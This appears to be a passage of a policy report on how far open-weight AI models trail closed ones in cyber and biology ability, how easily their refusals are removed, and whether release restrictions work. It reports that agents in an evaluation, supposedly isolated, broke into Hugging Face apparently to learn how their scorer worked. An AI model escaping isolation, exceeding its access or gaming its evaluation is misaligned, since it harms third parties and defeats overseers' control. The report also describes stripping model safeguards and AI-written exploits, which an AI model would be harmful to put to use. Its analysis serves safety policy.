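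The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested some of the same models. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest figure, an October estimate for cyber ability alone.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
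|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM‑5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM‑5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, summer | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, summer | GLM‑5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, summer | GLM‑5.2 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
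| Epoch AI, October | GLM‑5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is five or eight months behind, depending on the test, so the rise in estimates from four months in the summer to six or seven in October doesn't show that the lag is growing. Developers' own claims are less reliable. Z.ai placed GLM‑5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

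An average lag can also be misleading just after a closed model makes a large jump, which is when a developer is most likely to restrict it. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot, provides early evidence of how long restrictions hold. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. But when the testers asked Kimi K3 to write exploits for 41 known browser flaws, it never reached the most serious level, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached that level for 20 of the 41 on average. Attackers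 therefore had to wait about four months for an open model that could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network, and longer for one that could write browser exploits that serious.

By the end of October that wait was ending too. Epoch AI reported that GLM‑5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users, so Firefox users, who normally install updates quickly, could not yet install them.

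Open models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts would help a criminal who can try 71 different victims, but they wouldn't help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

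### The lag in biology

Nobody appears to have published a well-documented estimate of how many months open models lag behind closed ones in biology. The limited evidence suggests that they are close behind, at least on written questions. OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt‑oss‑120b, before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

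RAND has since tested several open-weight models. In an interview about the study, Steph Guerra called their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the best closed models, though she didn't name the models or give scores.

The history of Claude Opus 4 suggests that biology restrictions may not stay useful for long. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports that Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for this model after an internal trial in which it improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and by late July Alibaba had published an open-weight Qwen3 model with a slightly higher general score in Epoch AI's data. The score isn't specific to biology, so Qwen3 may have been less useful for those tasks, but two months is very little time to improve DNA screening.

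A small gap can also mean that a test is too easy to separate the models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent models had improved mostly on the harder tasks, which researchers think matter more to real-world risk. Closed models could be well ahead of open ones on the harder tasks and still have a similar average score.

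Some specialised biology tools have no lag because their makers publish them from the start. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about those of drug companies, which already keep much of their work private.

### Safeguards that survive publication

The lag matters more because open-weight models don't currently keep their safeguards. Guerra's team found that removing refusals is cheap. It also has to be done only once because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can publish the altered copy for everyone else to download.

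Some users wouldn't need an altered copy. GLM‑5.2 refused most of the openly malicious security questions, but when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The biology test didn't check whether the answers were correct.

Researchers have tried, without reliable success, to make removing a model's refusals take about as much work as training the model again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that some models now withstand thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but that an attacker may be able to run that many steps in minutes at little cost. According to Tse and colleagues, methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model have tended to hide it instead.

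Filtering the training data has worked better. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, filtered models resisted harmful retraining and did just as well on unrelated tasks. But researchers don't yet know which documents produce which abilities, or how to find every dangerous document in a huge collection. Filtering would also hinder a novice in biology more than someone with expert sources, who could supply the missing information.

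Few developers check how their models behave after tampering. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 against four kinds of evaluation suited to open release. One family met all four, and most met none. Such checks matter more as models grow, because the difference between what a model will do with and without its safeguards gets larger.

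### Theft, borrowed accounts and added tools

Someone who stole the weights of Astra or Mythos would not have to wait for open models to catch up. A government would probably keep such a theft secret, so defenders would keep planning around a head start they no longer had. Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so theft mostly helps states and other well-funded groups, the attackers Guerra expects model restrictions to slow least.

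Using somebody else's account is easier than stealing weights, and attackers did it repeatedly in 2026. The developer can close the account once it notices, and the attacker never gets a permanent copy of the model. But the model's answers may help train a rival. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output, may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, restricting a function could lengthen the lag, because rivals couldn't train on the restricted answers.

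An attacker can also improve a weaker model without retraining it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, separate three ways of doing this:

- More computing per answer. With a new method of this kind, a small open Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3‑mini.
- Better tools and instructions. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a zero-day.
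- Special data or equipment that the developer never had. Specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computing.

Restricted data would mainly help the few organisations that hold it. Tools spread more easily because anyone can copy a published design. They may also reduce the expertise needed for biological work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological software, but recommended further tests of whether agents can design anything with it.

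Closed models benefit from better tools too, so open models may stay just as far behind. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for a particular attack. Tools can bring an older open model up to that level before it matches the restricted model's test scores.

### What access limits never cover

Limits on public access don't apply to the developer's own use. OpenAI was using its agents itself when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

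### Whether a short lag makes restriction futile

Some people conclude from these figures that restricting closed models is futile. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this view when they argue that rivals can match a new capability within months. Others conclude that developers should also limit open releases.

The argument that restrictions are futile is strong where defenders are slow. Even in seven months, a slow water company would fix only 16% to 29% of its exposed systems, while organisations at Verizon's median patching speed would fix 97%.

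The lag partly depends on what open-weight developers choose to publish, but the futility argument also assumes it is fixed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a 2024 report in which the US telecommunications agency NTIA found too little evidence to justify limits on open weights. The agency recommended that the government prepare to monitor the models and act if they became more dangerous. Open models have since become far more capable, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds that governments still have no clear procedure for acting. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't cover open models.

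Limits on open release would have drawbacks. Hugging Face used GLM‑5.2 to help defend itself in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Outside researchers also need model weights for some safety work. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that this research, and the public awareness that open models create, reduce the risk of people losing control of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that publishing some models might enable serious misuse, and that keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power.

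Restrictions don't have to cover every open model, because holding one back achieves little once an equally capable model is public. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend light checks for models well below the best closed ones and stricter checks for models closer to them. The release that matters most is the first to make a dangerous ability freely available, and in 2026 that release usually came from a Chinese developer.

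### What either conclusion would ask of Chinese developers

If restriction is futile, other countries don't need to ask anything of Chinese developers, who would go on publishing models. Those countries would work on patching, DNA screening and recovery plans in the months before open models catch up.

Limiting open release would require Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba to act together, because any one of them could end the delay on its own. They could keep releasing open models while testing each one with its refusals removed, filtering dangerous biology from the training data, and waiting longer between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights.

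Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, only 11 days later. UK AISI and CAISI released their results on 23 July, including the finding that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If every leading open-weight developer waited an extra six months between launching a service and publishing the weights, a lag of four to seven months would become ten to thirteen.

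Z.ai has already accepted part of this idea, as its staged release of GLM‑5.3 shows. But it eventually published the weights, and that model then produced the Firefox exploits. A longer wait would also hurt companies whose models are months behind, since free weights are one of the few things they can offer that OpenAI and Anthropic don't.

The US government can't impose such a waiting period on Chinese companies. China's government could, and in July it was reported to be considering export restrictions on models for its own reasons. The two governments could also discuss a common waiting period in their AI talks. A limit that applied only to American developers would barely change how long open models take to catch up, because the leading open models are currently Chinese. It would also make anyone who wanted a strong open model more dependent on Chinese ones.
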